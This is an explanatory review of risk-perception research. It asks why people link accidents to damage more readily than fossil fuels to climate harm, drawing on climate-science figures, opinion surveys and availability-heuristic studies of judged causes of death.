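# Indirect Effects in Risk Perception: Why Accidents Are Linked to Damage More Readily Than Fossil Fuels to Climate Harm

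## Direct and indirect effects, and what perceived risk means

Research on risk perception examines how likely people think a harm is, how bad they think it would be and what they think causes it. Psychologists have studied these judgements since the 1970s, often using technologies such as nuclear power, cars and pesticides as examples. A recurring problem is how people judge indirect harms. Someone who sees a car hit a wall easily connects the crash with the driver's broken leg. Burning a litre of petrol on the same road also does damage, through its effect on the atmosphere, but no bystander sees that damage happen and no injured person could trace an injury to that litre.

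People may link accidents to damage more readily than they link fossil fuels to climate harm, but testing this hypothesis requires some definitions. A direct, or first-order, effect follows from an event with no intermediate step that people would name. An indirect, or higher-order, effect occurs through one or more intermediate effects. A causal chain is a series of events in which each causes the next. Diffuse harm is spread over many people, places or years, with many contributors and no single identifiable event. An effect can be indirect without being diffuse. For example, a power cut that stops a hospital ventilator harms the patient through an intermediate step, but the harm has one cause, one victim and one date.

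An effect is direct when people would name no step between it and its cause, even if physical steps exist. When a car hits a wall and someone inside breaks a leg, the metal crumples, the dashboard moves backwards and the load becomes too great for the bone. People leave out these steps and call the injury a direct effect. They also disagree about which effects are direct. In an experiment in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, 136 participants drew diagrams of a story in which one agent's act led to a second agent's act and then to an outcome. About half drew only this chain. Another 24% added an arrow straight from the first agent to the outcome, making that agent both a direct and an indirect cause.

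*On the Interpretation and Use of Mediation* (Agler and De Boeck, 2017) describes the standard statistical method, which splits the total effect of X on Y into a part that passes through a middle variable M and a part that does not. If a is the effect of X on M, and b is the effect of M on Y, the indirect effect is the product ab and the direct effect is the remainder. Here too, some of the apparent direct effect may turn out to be indirect when the model includes another middle variable.

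### The fossil-fuel chain, link by link

Fossil fuels harm people through a chain of seven stages: burning, emission, accumulation, trapped heat, warming, changes in extreme weather, and harm to people. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, provides the fullest review of the evidence. Its latest assessment of the physical science dates from 2021, and the next is about two years away. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, update the main figures every year using methods that closely match the IPCC's.

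Burning fossil fuel emits carbon dioxide (CO2) immediately. Carbon in the fuel combines with oxygen from the air, so a litre of petrol yields about 2.3 kilograms of CO2, more than the petrol itself weighed. This chemistry is beyond dispute, but the world total is an estimate. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes from fossil fuels for the year, and 43.3 billion tonnes including deforestation and other land-use changes. Forster and colleagues attach an uncertainty of 8% to fossil emissions and 70% to land-use emissions.

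Roughly half of the gas then stays in the air. Land and ocean took up 49% of emissions over the past decade, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The concentration of CO2 is projected to reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54% above its pre-industrial level. Each emission raises the concentration immediately, and the extra gas then declines only slowly. Allan, Arias and colleagues, in the *Summary for Policymakers* of the 2021 IPCC assessment, describe the cause of the rise as "unequivocal", stating it as a fact without attaching a probability.

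The added gas starts trapping heat as soon as it enters the air. Climate scientists express this effect as forcing, the change in the planet's energy budget since 1750 in watts per square metre. Forster and colleagues estimate 2.37 watts for CO2 in 2025 and 3.10 for all human influences, with a range of 2.35 to 3.83 for the total. Much of the uncertainty comes from aerosols, fine particles that cool the planet and also come from burning fuel. Earth's energy imbalance, the gap between the energy the planet takes in and gives off, provides a separate check. It has risen 40% since the last IPCC report, according to the policy brief from IGCC (2026), the project behind the annual indicators. About nine tenths of the surplus heat goes into the ocean.

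This is why warming lags behind emission, though by less than many people might guess. Ricke and Caldeira (2014), in *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after carbon dioxide emission*, combined carbon-cycle and climate models and found a median of 10.1 years between an emission and its peak warming, with a 90% range of 6.6 to 30.7 years. Zickfeld and Herrington (2015), in *The time lag between a carbon dioxide emission and maximum warming increases*, explain that warming peaks when the cooling from CO2 slowly leaving the air balances the warming from the ocean absorbing less and less heat.

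Zickfeld and Herrington then varied the size of the emission in a single climate model. After a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon, equal to about eight and a half years of present CO2 emissions, the highest temperature of the first century came in year 11. With 1,000 billion tonnes the peak came in year 31, and with 5,000 billion tonnes in year 785. Most of the warming comes early even when the peak is late. For the pulse of 1,000 billion tonnes, 93% of it had arrived by year 10. Much of the warming from a litre of petrol therefore reaches the driver's own generation, and it then lasts for centuries.

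Allan and colleagues also treat human influence on warming as unequivocal. Forster and colleagues' newer figures put human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025, rising by 0.27°C per decade. Natural swings can push averages over a few years above that level. St. John (2025) reported for the Associated Press that the three-year average had passed 1.5°C for the first time.

A single ratio summarises the causal chain from CO2 emissions to warming. Allan and colleagues estimate that each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 raises the global temperature by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. At that rate, burning a litre of petrol warms the planet by about a millionth of a billionth of a degree, and a year of the world's CO2 emissions warms it by about 0.02°C.

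Warming changes the weather without further delay, but the strength of the evidence depends on the kind of weather. Allan and colleagues call it virtually certain (a probability of at least 99% on the IPCC's scale) that hot extremes have become more frequent and intense across most land regions, and they have high confidence that human-induced climate change is the main driver. They call human influence the "likely" (at least 66%) main driver of changes in heavy rain. They have medium confidence that humans have contributed to drought in some regions, and low confidence in long-term trends in the total number of tropical cyclones.

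Scientists can also estimate how likely and how hot a single event would have been in an earlier, cooler climate. World Weather Attribution, an international research group, did this for the June 2026 heatwave in western Europe in *Fossil fuel emissions have rapidly worsened European heatwaves* (2026). A similar heatwave would have been about 3.5°C cooler by day in 1976 and about 2°C cooler in 2003. In 2003, such hot days were about ten times less likely and such hot nights more than a hundred times less likely. The circulation that carried hot air north resembled older patterns, so the researchers attribute the difference to the warmer background climate. Their comparison measures the effect of warming since those two years, while the evidence that fossil fuels caused the warming comes from the earlier links.

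Heat kills within days, but the last link in the causal chain is the hardest to observe. *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, by Barnes, Masselot and colleagues, estimated 50,391 heat-related deaths in 854 cities from June to August 2026, using each city's temperatures and the known relation between temperature and deaths at different ages. The same calculation for a world without human-caused warming, in which Europe would have been about 2.5°C cooler, gave 32,619 fewer deaths, a reduction of 65% (interval 53% to 73%). These are modelled deaths, and no doctor could identify which of the dead would have lived in the cooler world.

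In the severe heat between 17 June and 1 July, the share of deaths due to warming fell to 57%, because such temperatures would have been dangerous even in a pre-industrial climate. In Estonia and Bulgaria, where the summer was comparatively cool, the share was 81%, because temperatures there would barely have reached the level at which heat starts to cause deaths without warming. Climate change therefore accounts for a smaller share of the deaths in the heatwave that people are most likely to remember.

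### What separates the crash from the petrol

| Feature | Car crash | Litre of petrol burned |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | None that people would name | Six links from burning to harm |
| Delay | Seconds | About a decade to peak warming, which then persists |
| Number of contributors | Usually one or two drivers | Everyone who burns fuel or clears forest |
| Visibility | Wreck and injury in one place | Colourless gas, and damage that looks like ordinary bad weather |
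| Did anything go wrong? | Yes | No: the engine worked as its designers intended |

The two cases differ on all five features at once. If a survey found that people worry more about crashes than about exhaust gas, we could not tell whether the reason was the length of the causal chain, the delay, or the fact that a crash, unlike a drive to work, is a failure.

Other hazards combine these features differently. Smoking harms people after decades and involves no malfunction, but the smoker is the main contributor and usually the main victim. A radiation leak has a date, a place and an operator to blame, though its harm may be invisible and slow. A motorway pile-up can have thirty contributors and still be quick and visible. Comparing such hazards can help separate the explanations, which matters for how risks are communicated. If the number of steps is the obstacle, a clear account of the mechanism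 should help. If people respond mainly to malfunctions, even the best diagram of the greenhouse effect may not move them, because the process it shows involves no malfunction.

### Risk as calculated and risk as judged

Risk analysts usually define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A chemical plant with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 100 people has an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year. A pollutant that raises the yearly chance of death by one in a million for each of a million people has an expected toll of one death a year, ten times as high, although nobody will ever learn who died of it.

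Perceived risk is the danger as people judge it, and most people do not judge it by multiplying probability by harm. They may consider whether they chose the exposure, whether they trust the operator, whether children are among the victims and whether many deaths would happen at once. The analyst's calculation also depends on choices, so perceived risk is not simply a faulty version of it. The calculation counts a hundred deaths in one explosion the same as a hundred spread over a century, and it leaves out any consequence the analyst did not trace, as when an estimate of the risk of driving includes collisions but not exhaust.

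The availability heuristic, one of two psychological ideas that recur in explanations of the gap, is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It predicts that people will overestimate deaths from vivid causes and underestimate deaths from less vivid ones. Psychologists have tested this by asking people to estimate death tolls.

Dread is the factor in hazard ratings that combines catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, lack of control and gut fear. The public tends to see hazards that score high on dread, such as nuclear power, as riskier than one would expect from their yearly death counts.

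Neither idea refers to the number of steps between cause and harm. An explosion might seem riskier than exhaust gas simply because it is memorable and frightening, even if people understood equally well how each causes harm.

### When it is reasonable to discount a remote harm

Giving less weight to a distant consequence is often reasonable, because other causes can interfere at each step and the uncertainty of the links compounds. In an example from Agler and De Boeck, a chain of nine links, each with a correlation of 0.9, leaves a correlation of only 0.39 between its two ends. Many disturbances also fade as they spread.

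Discounting an indirect harm is a mistake when the intermediate steps do not reduce it, or when people lower their estimate only because someone has mentioned an intermediate step. Such discounting is hard to justify for climate change, because scientists can estimate warming directly from emissions instead of multiplying together uncertain estimates for each step. The estimate is 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, and its range already includes the uncertainty of the steps between. Further uncertainty remains about the effects of warming, much more for drought and cyclones than for heat.

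To judge whether people are right to discount an indirect effect, researchers need a benchmark. In a laboratory, they can build the causal chain themselves and so know how strong each link is. For fossil fuels, the benchmark has to come from physical science. By that standard, a driver is right to think that one litre of petrol makes no noticeable difference to the climate, but wrong to conclude from this that burning petrol makes no difference.

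## Do people link fossil fuels to climate harm? Interviews and surveys

Most Europeans, and between half and three fifths of Americans, tell pollsters that humans are changing the climate. In interviews, fewer people have mentioned carbon dioxide without a prompt. The difference matters to the hypothesis because a driver can know that burning petrol warms the planet without thinking of it when buying fuel, or can think of it and buy the fuel anyway. Surveys mostly measure whether people know about the link. They also cover only the climate side of the comparison, because pollsters have little reason to ask whether car crashes cause injuries. We can only assume that nearly everyone would agree that they do.

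### Ozone holes and spray cans

The early evidence comes from mental-model interviews, which explore a person's simplified picture of what causes what. The interviewer starts with an open question and notes what the person brings up before any prompting. Kempton, in *American Lay Conceptions of Global Warming*, interviewed Americans from many walks of life and found that most had heard of the greenhouse effect. They had fitted it into things they already knew about, such as ozone depletion, air pollution and ordinary temperature differences between seasons and places.

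Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues (1994), in *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, found that their interviewees thought global warming was bad and very likely, and many thought it had already begun. Interviewees often named cars and factories as its main causes, but also aerosol spray cans and pollution in general. Some took "greenhouse effect" literally and expected a hot, steamy climate. The remedies they suggested were mostly general pollution control, and they made few links to carbon dioxide or energy use.

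The ozone mistake is more reasonable than it looks. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light, and spray cans used to contain chemicals that destroy it. Someone who thinks that a hole in this layer lets in extra heat will blame spray cans for warming and expect more skin cancer, as many of the interviewees did. Ozone loss also causes harm in several steps. A can releases an invisible gas, the gas thins the ozone layer, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and some people develop cancer years later. Millions of people contribute to this harm. The public had learned these steps well enough to apply them to the wrong problem, which is evidence against the idea that people cannot grasp a harm that arrives in several steps.

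Bostrom, Crosman and colleagues, in *Got gas?*, counted the causes of climate change that interviewees volunteered. Of 37 people interviewed in Pittsburgh in 1992, 85% mentioned air pollution and 19%, or seven people, mentioned carbon dioxide. Of 56 people interviewed in Seattle in 2008, 60% mentioned air pollution and 35% mentioned carbon dioxide. The share who mentioned pollution controls as a remedy fell from 51% to 9%. The samples are small, and some of the change may reflect differences between the two cities.

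People who blame climate change on "pollution" are often thinking of the wrong substance from the right source, since the same exhaust pipe emits both soot and carbon dioxide. The error matters for remedies because a filter that catches soot and sulphur lets carbon dioxide through. Some of the filtered particles cool the planet, so cleaner exhaust can even add a little warming. Political language may not help people tell the two apart. Bostrom and colleagues note that the term "carbon pollution" has become much more common in policy debates.

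The companion paper to the interview study, *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?* (Read, Bostrom and colleagues, 1994), reports a questionnaire based on the interview answers and given to two groups of well-educated volunteers. Even these people poorly understood that any large warming would come mainly from carbon dioxide. Researchers gave the same questionnaire to a similar sample in 2009. Few people now mentioned ozone depletion, and far more named energy use as a cause without prompting, although many also cited natural cycles. Many still did not seem to know that fossil fuels are the largest single source of carbon dioxide.

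When asked directly, people gave the old answers again. In a 2010 national survey, large majorities of Americans wrongly thought that the ozone hole and spray cans cause global warming, though many also knew that cars and fossil fuels do. Someone who ticks everything that sounds bad for the environment will get fossil fuels right without necessarily knowing that they cause warming. Some later questionnaires therefore include false causes, such as nuclear power and insecticides, as well as true ones.

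Open-ended questions have problems too. In *Making the links*, interviewers asked 22 Canadians what "global environmental change" meant. Thirteen mentioned pollution in general, eleven the ozone hole and eight greenhouse gas emissions. The phrase covers more than climate change, so the ozone hole was a reasonable answer. The answers about health are more informative. Seventeen people mentioned health effects, but of those who went into detail, eight described air pollution and only five described heat.

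### When the pollster names the cause

Recent surveys are much larger, and their questions name the cause. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), 48% of 3,524 US adults said in March that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity "such as burning fossil fuels". Another 22% chose natural patterns, 12% saw no solid evidence of warming and 17% were not sure. The share choosing human activity has stayed between 45% and 53% since 2016, while the planet has warmed by about a quarter of a degree.

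Other pollsters get higher figures. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, 2026) surveyed 1,068 American adults in April and found that 59% thought global warming was mostly human-caused and 27% mostly natural. In February, YouGov (2026) also found that 59% thought the climate was changing "as a result of human activity", though that wording does not include "mostly".

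Wording probably explains much of the gap. In an earlier Pew poll, cited in NCSE's *The latest on public opinion about climate change*, respondents rated how much human activity, again with fossil fuels as the example, contributes to climate change. Forty-five percent said a great deal, 29% said some, and only a quarter said little or nothing. Someone who believes in both human and natural causes could answer either way when asked which is the main one.

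The highest figure comes from Europe. Interviewers for the European Commission's Eurobarometer survey questioned 26,319 people in all 27 member states in February and March 2025, and 84% agreed that human activity causes climate change, according to CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain. People tend to agree with statements that an interviewer reads to them, which may explain part of the gap with the American figures but is unlikely to explain a gap of 25 points or more.

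None of these questions isolates fossil fuels. Pew gives fossil fuels as an example of human activity, and a respondent who blames spray cans would choose the same answer as one who blames coal. The percentages therefore probably overstate how many people know the link between fossil fuels and climate change.

More Americans expect global warming to do harm than think people are its main cause. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 68% thought it would do a moderate amount or a great deal of harm to future generations, so at least 9% must expect such harm without blaming the warming mainly on people. Kennedy and Pula (2026), in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, used the same March survey as the Pew figures above and found that 46% of adults thought climate change was already harming people in the United States a great deal or quite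 a bit. About three quarters saw at least some harm.

### Twelve possible effects in Ireland

A person may believe that people warm the planet without believing that warming hurts people, or the reverse. In *Mental models of climate policy among the public*, Martin, Shier and colleagues (2026) mapped causal beliefs of this kind among 1,200 Irish adults in October and November 2025. Recruitment quotas matched the sample to the population by age, gender, region and social grade, and participants did not know beforehand that the subject was climate change.

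The researchers chose four topics: climate change, climate policy, economic growth, and health and wellbeing in society. Each topic could affect the other three, so there were 12 possible effects. For each pair of topics, participants could say that one increases or decreases the other, that neither affects the other, or that they affect each other in some way the participant was unsure of. Software then drew the answers as a diagram, which participants could correct and rate.

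| Possible effect | Increases | Decreases | No effect | Unsure or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth on wellbeing | 55% | 6% | 25% | 15% |
| Growth on climate change | 37% | 5% | 35% | 24% |
| Growth on policy | 19% | 9% | 47% | 25% |
| Climate change on wellbeing | 11% | 48% | 24% | 17% |
| Climate change on policy | 39% | 2% | 46% | 13% |
| Climate change on growth | 6% | 25% | 45% | 24% |
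| Policy on climate change | 7% | 46% | 34% | 13% |
| Policy on wellbeing | 45% | 12% | 24% | 19% |
| Policy on growth | 16% | 27% | 32% | 25% |
| Wellbeing on growth | 38% | 2% | 46% | 15% |
| Wellbeing on policy | 14% | 3% | 64% | 19% |
| Wellbeing on climate change | 6% | 9% | 68% | 17% |

More than half the sample agreed on only three of the 12 answers, which were that growth improves wellbeing and that wellbeing affects neither climate change nor policy. While 37% said growth increases climate change, 35% saw no effect. Another question found that 48% thought climate change worsens wellbeing.

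Together, the last two beliefs form a causal chain in which growth harms people through its effect on the climate. Martin and colleagues do not report how many participants held both. If the beliefs were unrelated, about 18% would hold both (48% of 37%). The association between the two answers was weak (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the true share is probably close to a fifth. About three times as many people believed that growth directly benefits wellbeing. This fits the hypothesis, but it could also be because people find it easier to connect growth with benefits than with harms.

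The researchers then checked whether participants fell into camps, such as one that saw climate policy as a threat to prosperity and another that saw growth as the problem. If so, certain answers should go together, but they did not. Associations between answers about different pairs ranged from 0.13 to 0.32. A cluster analysis, which groups participants by how similar their answers are, produced no recognisable groups, either with all 12 effects or with the four that seemed most important. When the researchers divided participants into eight groups anyway in the second analysis, the largest groups changed with the order of the rows in the data, which should make no difference.

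To check whether their method could have missed distinct groups of participants, Martin and colleagues created two artificial groups in their data. They assigned 500 participants to a "green" model and 500 to a sceptical one, and gave each of those participants' four answers a 50% chance of changing to match the assigned model. The same method then found both groups in all 25 random reorderings. It detected no such groups in the real sample, which also had no single dominant model.

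Participants were fairly confident, rating their confidence at 5.4 out of 7 on average, and they gave the diagrams of their own thinking the same score. Depending on the effect, 51% to 72% said it applied in both the short and the long term, so most did not see climate change as entirely in the future. Between 62% and 71% said it affected some groups differently from others.

The study provides little evidence on whether people link fossil fuels to climate change, however, because none of its four topics was energy or emissions. Someone who believes an economy can grow on wind power could answer that growth has "no effect" on climate change and still know that coal contributes to it. Someone else could tick "increases" while thinking of cattle, which matter more to emissions in Ireland than in most of Europe. The 37% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of people who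 know the fossil-fuel link. The researchers also prompted participants with the topics, and they have no evidence yet on whether people use these mental models when judging a real policy. They suspect that some participants chose "no effect" to avoid seeming ignorant.

### Does climate change feel far away?

A popular explanation for inaction on climate change is psychological distance: people see it as happening later, elsewhere and to others, so they give priority to nearer concerns. Keller's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Helpful Abstraction, Barrier to Urgency, or Both?*, traces the idea to construal level theory, according to which people picture near things concretely and distant things abstractly. In this theory, distance can be in place or time, or come from social difference or uncertainty.

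In some surveys, people expect climate change to harm others more than themselves. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 68% of Americans expected harm to future generations, 64% to the world's poor, 58% to people in the United States, 51% to their own community and 45% to themselves. In Europe, 85% called climate change a serious problem, but only 38% felt personally exposed to environmental and climate risks, according to *Climate change*, a summary from the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT). Interviews in Romania and Belgium show how people can notice effects at home and still associate them more with other places. One Romanian in *How Climate Change Science Is Reflected in People’s Minds* described storms, droughts and floods at home, then added that the effects were more visible in Africa and Asia.

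But in the same American survey, 47% said global warming was harming people in the country "right now", 46% said they had experienced its effects themselves, and 77% worried that extreme heat might harm their local area. Nearly half of the Americans in the YouGov poll expected to see catastrophic effects in their lifetimes.

The decline from "future generations" to "me" is not necessarily a mistake either. Poor countries have suffered some of the worst extreme weather of recent years, as Keller points out, and people born later will live with more warming, so the Romanian who looked to Africa and Asia was partly right. A general habit of rating one's own chances better than other people's, unrelated to climate, would produce the same decline.

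Keller's systematic review found that studies had used many different methods and produced inconsistent evidence. Construal level theory predicts that people will think about a nearer threat more concretely and weigh immediate benefits and drawbacks, including the drawback of giving up the car. It does not predict that a nearer threat will motivate them more. In Keller's own experiment, people read about a flood either in a country they felt close to or in one they did not. Their emotional reactions differed, but their perception of the risk, support for policies and behaviour did not.

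Bruine de Bruin, Sleboda and Gatiso (2025), in *Global public concerns about climate change*, analysed answers from 121 countries in the 2021 World Risk Poll, a survey for the Lloyd's Register Foundation. People were more concerned about climate change if they had more education, or if severe weather had harmed them or someone they knew. This pattern generally held across continents and in countries with high and low disaster risk.

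These are correlations, and the influence could run both ways, since people already worried about the climate may be more likely to report a flood as a harm. Living through a flood also shows people the damage but not its connection to fossil fuels, which they have to learn about elsewhere. Saunders, Pomati and Pidgeon (2026), in *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, cite studies on both sides of whether extreme weather raises the perceived risk, and note that the strength of most such factors varies greatly between countries. In their own data from 28 countries, people who regularly attended religious services generally saw less risk.

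### The same chain, a different party

In the United States, political identity predicts the answers better than any feature of the hazard can. Three quarters of Democrats and people who lean Democratic told Pew Research Center that warming is mostly human-caused, compared with 21% of Republicans and people who lean Republican. The gap has been at least 46 points in every such survey since 2016. The invisibility of the gas, the delay before harm and the number of causal links are the same for both groups, so these features cannot explain the disagreement. They might still help explain why a quarter of the Democratic group did not say that warming is mostly human-caused.

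The link between education and views on the cause of climate change differs by party. Among Democrats, 90% of those with a postgraduate degree blamed human activity, compared with 63% of those with a high school diploma or less. Among Republicans, about one in five did so at every level of education, and the more educated were more likely to choose natural patterns (48% against 29%). If lack of knowledge were the obstacle, more education should make people in both parties more likely to blame human activity. At least in America, the worldwide link between education and concern evidently depends on what educated people's peers believe. Some respondents may also answer to show which side they are on, which is hard to distinguish from belief in a survey.

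Age matters too, but only among Republicans. About 40% of Republicans under 30 said human activity was the main cause, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over.

Martin and colleagues suggest that Irish views on climate policy have not yet divided politically in this way, but they could not test this because they did not analyse their participants' party or background.

### Thinking of it, and acting on it

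People can know about a cause without thinking of it. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 69% of Americans said they rarely or never discuss global warming with family and friends. Only 17% heard people they know talk about it at least once a month, down from a peak of 25%, and the share who heard about it that often in the media had fallen from 57% to 39%. Respondents probably overstate how often they think about the issue. In the Environmental Voter Project's *July 2025 Survey* (2025), 42% of American adults believed they thought about addressing climate change more often than other Americans did, and 25% less often. No survey has questioned people as they fill a tank, so the interviews remain the best evidence on what they think of unprompted.

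Whether people act also depends on whether they think acting would work. Kennedy and Pula asked Americans who saw at least some harm from climate change which groups could do a lot to reduce it. About two thirds or more named each of the federal government, large businesses, the energy industry and technology companies, but no more than half named ordinary Americans. Someone who understands the causal chain may therefore keep driving because they doubt that stopping would help much. In a Yale and George Mason survey, 29% of Americans said they had bought from a company in the past year to reward it for climate action.

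People can also support climate policy without thinking that humans are the main cause of warming. Among Republicans, 54% favoured American participation in international efforts on climate change, but only 21% thought that warming was mostly human-caused. At least 33% of Republicans therefore supported international action without attributing warming mainly to people.

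## Judged deaths from 41 causes and the availability heuristic

Most people in the interview studies did not mention carbon dioxide unprompted, whereas car crashes and murders come to mind easily. In the 1970s, psychologists began to test whether ease of recall distorts people's judgments of danger by asking them how many Americans died of various causes and comparing their answers with official statistics.

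### Words that start with K

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named the availability heuristic in *Availability*. In their account, people can sense how easily examples would come to mind without listing any. In one of the studies, students had seven seconds to guess how many flowers, Russian novelists or members of some other category they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the guesses correlated strongly (0.93) with the numbers that students actually produced.

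The heuristic usually works because common things are usually easier to recall. It misleads when something other than frequency makes examples easy to find. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of the letters K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of an English word. Words that start with K come to mind easily, but a typical text contains about twice as many words with K in third place. All five letters are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, and the median guess was that first place was twice as common.

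The researchers chose these letters because they appear more often in third place in a word than in first, which is true of only eight consonants in the word count they used. Someone who knew that most consonants are more common at the start of a word would therefore have made the same mistake without trying to recall any words.

### 106 pairs of causes

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, applied the idea to causes of death. They chose 41 causes from American statistics, ranging in frequency from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the country since 1949, to all diseases together. They gave 106 pairs of these causes to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation whose members the researchers considered some of the best-informed people in town. For each pair, participants said which cause was more likely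 to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. The researchers averaged the ratios with the geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very large answers.

| More common cause | Less common cause | True ratio | Students' average answer | League members' average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle accidents | Diabetes | 1.4 | Vehicles, 356 times | Vehicles, 100 times |
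| Suicide | Homicide | 1.3 | Homicide, 5 times | Homicide, 7 times |
| Stroke | All accidents | 1.85 | Accidents, 25 times | Accidents, 8 times |
| All diseases | All accidents | 15 | Diseases, 1.6 times | Diseases, 12 times |
| Asthma | Tornadoes | 21 | Tornadoes, 3 times | Asthma, 3.5 times |
| Lightning | Botulism | 52 | Botulism, 3 times | Botulism, 3 times |
| Asthma | Botulism | 920 | Asthma, 1.5 times | Asthma, 9 times |

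Students picked the more common cause in 71% of all pairs and League members in 77%, and both groups usually succeeded when one cause was at least twice as common as the other. They were much less accurate when estimating how many times more common it was. The typical student's answers were wrong by an average factor of about 22, and the typical League member's by about 18.

Difficulty with large numbers cannot fully explain this. Other students did the same task with pairs of English words and pairs of occupations, and their estimated ratios were much closer to the truth.

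### Two kinds of error

A wrong ratio does not show which of the two causes people misjudged. Lichtenstein and colleagues therefore asked another 74 students to estimate the yearly number of deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. These are some of the first group's answers:

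| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Estimate relative to the trend for causes that common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 2.0 times |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 1.8 times |
| Floods | 205 | 863 | 1.8 times |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 times |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.1 times |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 times |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 6.8 times |
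| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.54 times |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.49 times |

The students overestimated deaths from causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from more common causes. Lichtenstein and colleagues called this the primary bias. They then drew a curve through all the estimates. Estimates for botulism, tornadoes, floods, homicide and accidents lay above the curve, while those for asthma, diabetes, stroke and heart disease lay below it. The researchers linked this secondary bias, rather than the primary one, to vivid, sensational events.

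The two biases can have opposite effects on the same estimate. Students guessed fewer than half the actual number of murders, yet their guess was about twice what the trend predicted for a cause that common. Their estimate for all accidents was also too low, but it was higher than their estimate for all diseases, which killed 15 times as many people. When researchers say that people overestimate vivid causes, they often mean only that people overestimate them relative to other causes.

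The size of the estimates also depended on the starting figure. Students who heard the electrocution figure gave lower estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, but the pattern around the curve was almost the same in both groups.

Explaining the bias did not remove it. The researchers told 30 students that publicity and memorable cases can distort such judgements, and asked them to avoid this. These students did no better than students who were not warned. In another test, students tried to improve on earlier wrong answers. They improved 54% of them with the explanation and 52% without it.

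### What people die of and what newspapers print

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage contributed to the bias in people's estimates. They counted the deaths reported in a local newspaper, the Eugene *Register-Guard*, on 184 days in 1975. They found 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide killed more Americans. They also found 36 tornado deaths and none from diabetes or breast cancer. Of the eight features they measured for each cause, the number of deaths in the newspaper correlated most strongly with the secondary bias in the direct estimates (0.59 in one group and 0.56 in the other).

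Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic looked at the press more closely in *Newspaper coverage of causes of death* (1979). Their main result, according to a passage in Seenthis' *Charting Death*, was that newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about all diseases, and that the homicide articles were more than twice as long. By the death rates in the 1978 study, diseases killed about 92 times as many people as homicide.

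News coverage of causes of death is still unbalanced. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared American deaths in 2023 with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Homicide and drug overdoses received more than their share of coverage, and heart disease and cancer received less, according to FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025). In an earlier Our World in Data comparison, published by Nieman Lab (2019), homicide was over-represented by a factor of about 31 and heart disease under-represented by a factor of about 10.

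Newspaper coverage of death is skewed because editors report new events, such as murders, rather than death rates that have barely changed since the day before. Readers presumably know this, so skewed coverage does not prove that they have a skewed picture of death. To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare what people read, the deaths of people they have known, and their estimates of how many people die from each cause.

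### Acquaintances, headlines or noise

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, made this comparison in Germany. They pointed out that earlier researchers had usually brought in availability after the fact, to explain errors they had already found. They wrote four explanations as formulas that predict how many people will choose each cause in a pair:

- **Recall.** People think of relatives, friends and acquaintances who died of each cause. If a group recalls 30 deaths from heart disease and 10 from breast cancer, about 75% should choose heart disease.
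- **Fluency.** People go by how familiar the words are, which the researchers measured by counting phrases such as "died from breast cancer" in German newspapers.
- **Regression to the mean.** People keep a roughly accurate tally of deaths, but errors in memory pull every figure towards the average.
- **Category.** People know roughly how deadly diseases, accidents and natural hazards are on average, and judge each cause by its category.

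Regression to the mean can produce the primary bias, in which people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, even if vividness has no effect. Hertwig and colleagues moved each true figure a tenth of the way towards the average for the whole list. This raises Germany's 800 yearly homicides to about 4,800 and lowers its 411,000 deaths from heart disease to about 374,000.

Forty-five students judged the 106 American pairs and got 71% right, as scored against German death rates. Recall and regression to the mean predicted their choices best, and almost equally well. Newspaper counts did worse, though they did well when another group of students compared types of cancer. Recall and regression were nearly tied partly because people's experience is a fairly good guide. The number of deaths people recalled among acquaintances correlated at 0.77 with the true numbers, so a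 person who counts acquaintances and a person with a slightly noisy tally will often give the same answer.

Regression to the mean cannot explain why people judge two equally common causes differently. In Germany, road accidents killed about 8,030 people a year and accidental falls about 7,990. The median estimates were 13,500 for road accidents and 1,000 for falls.

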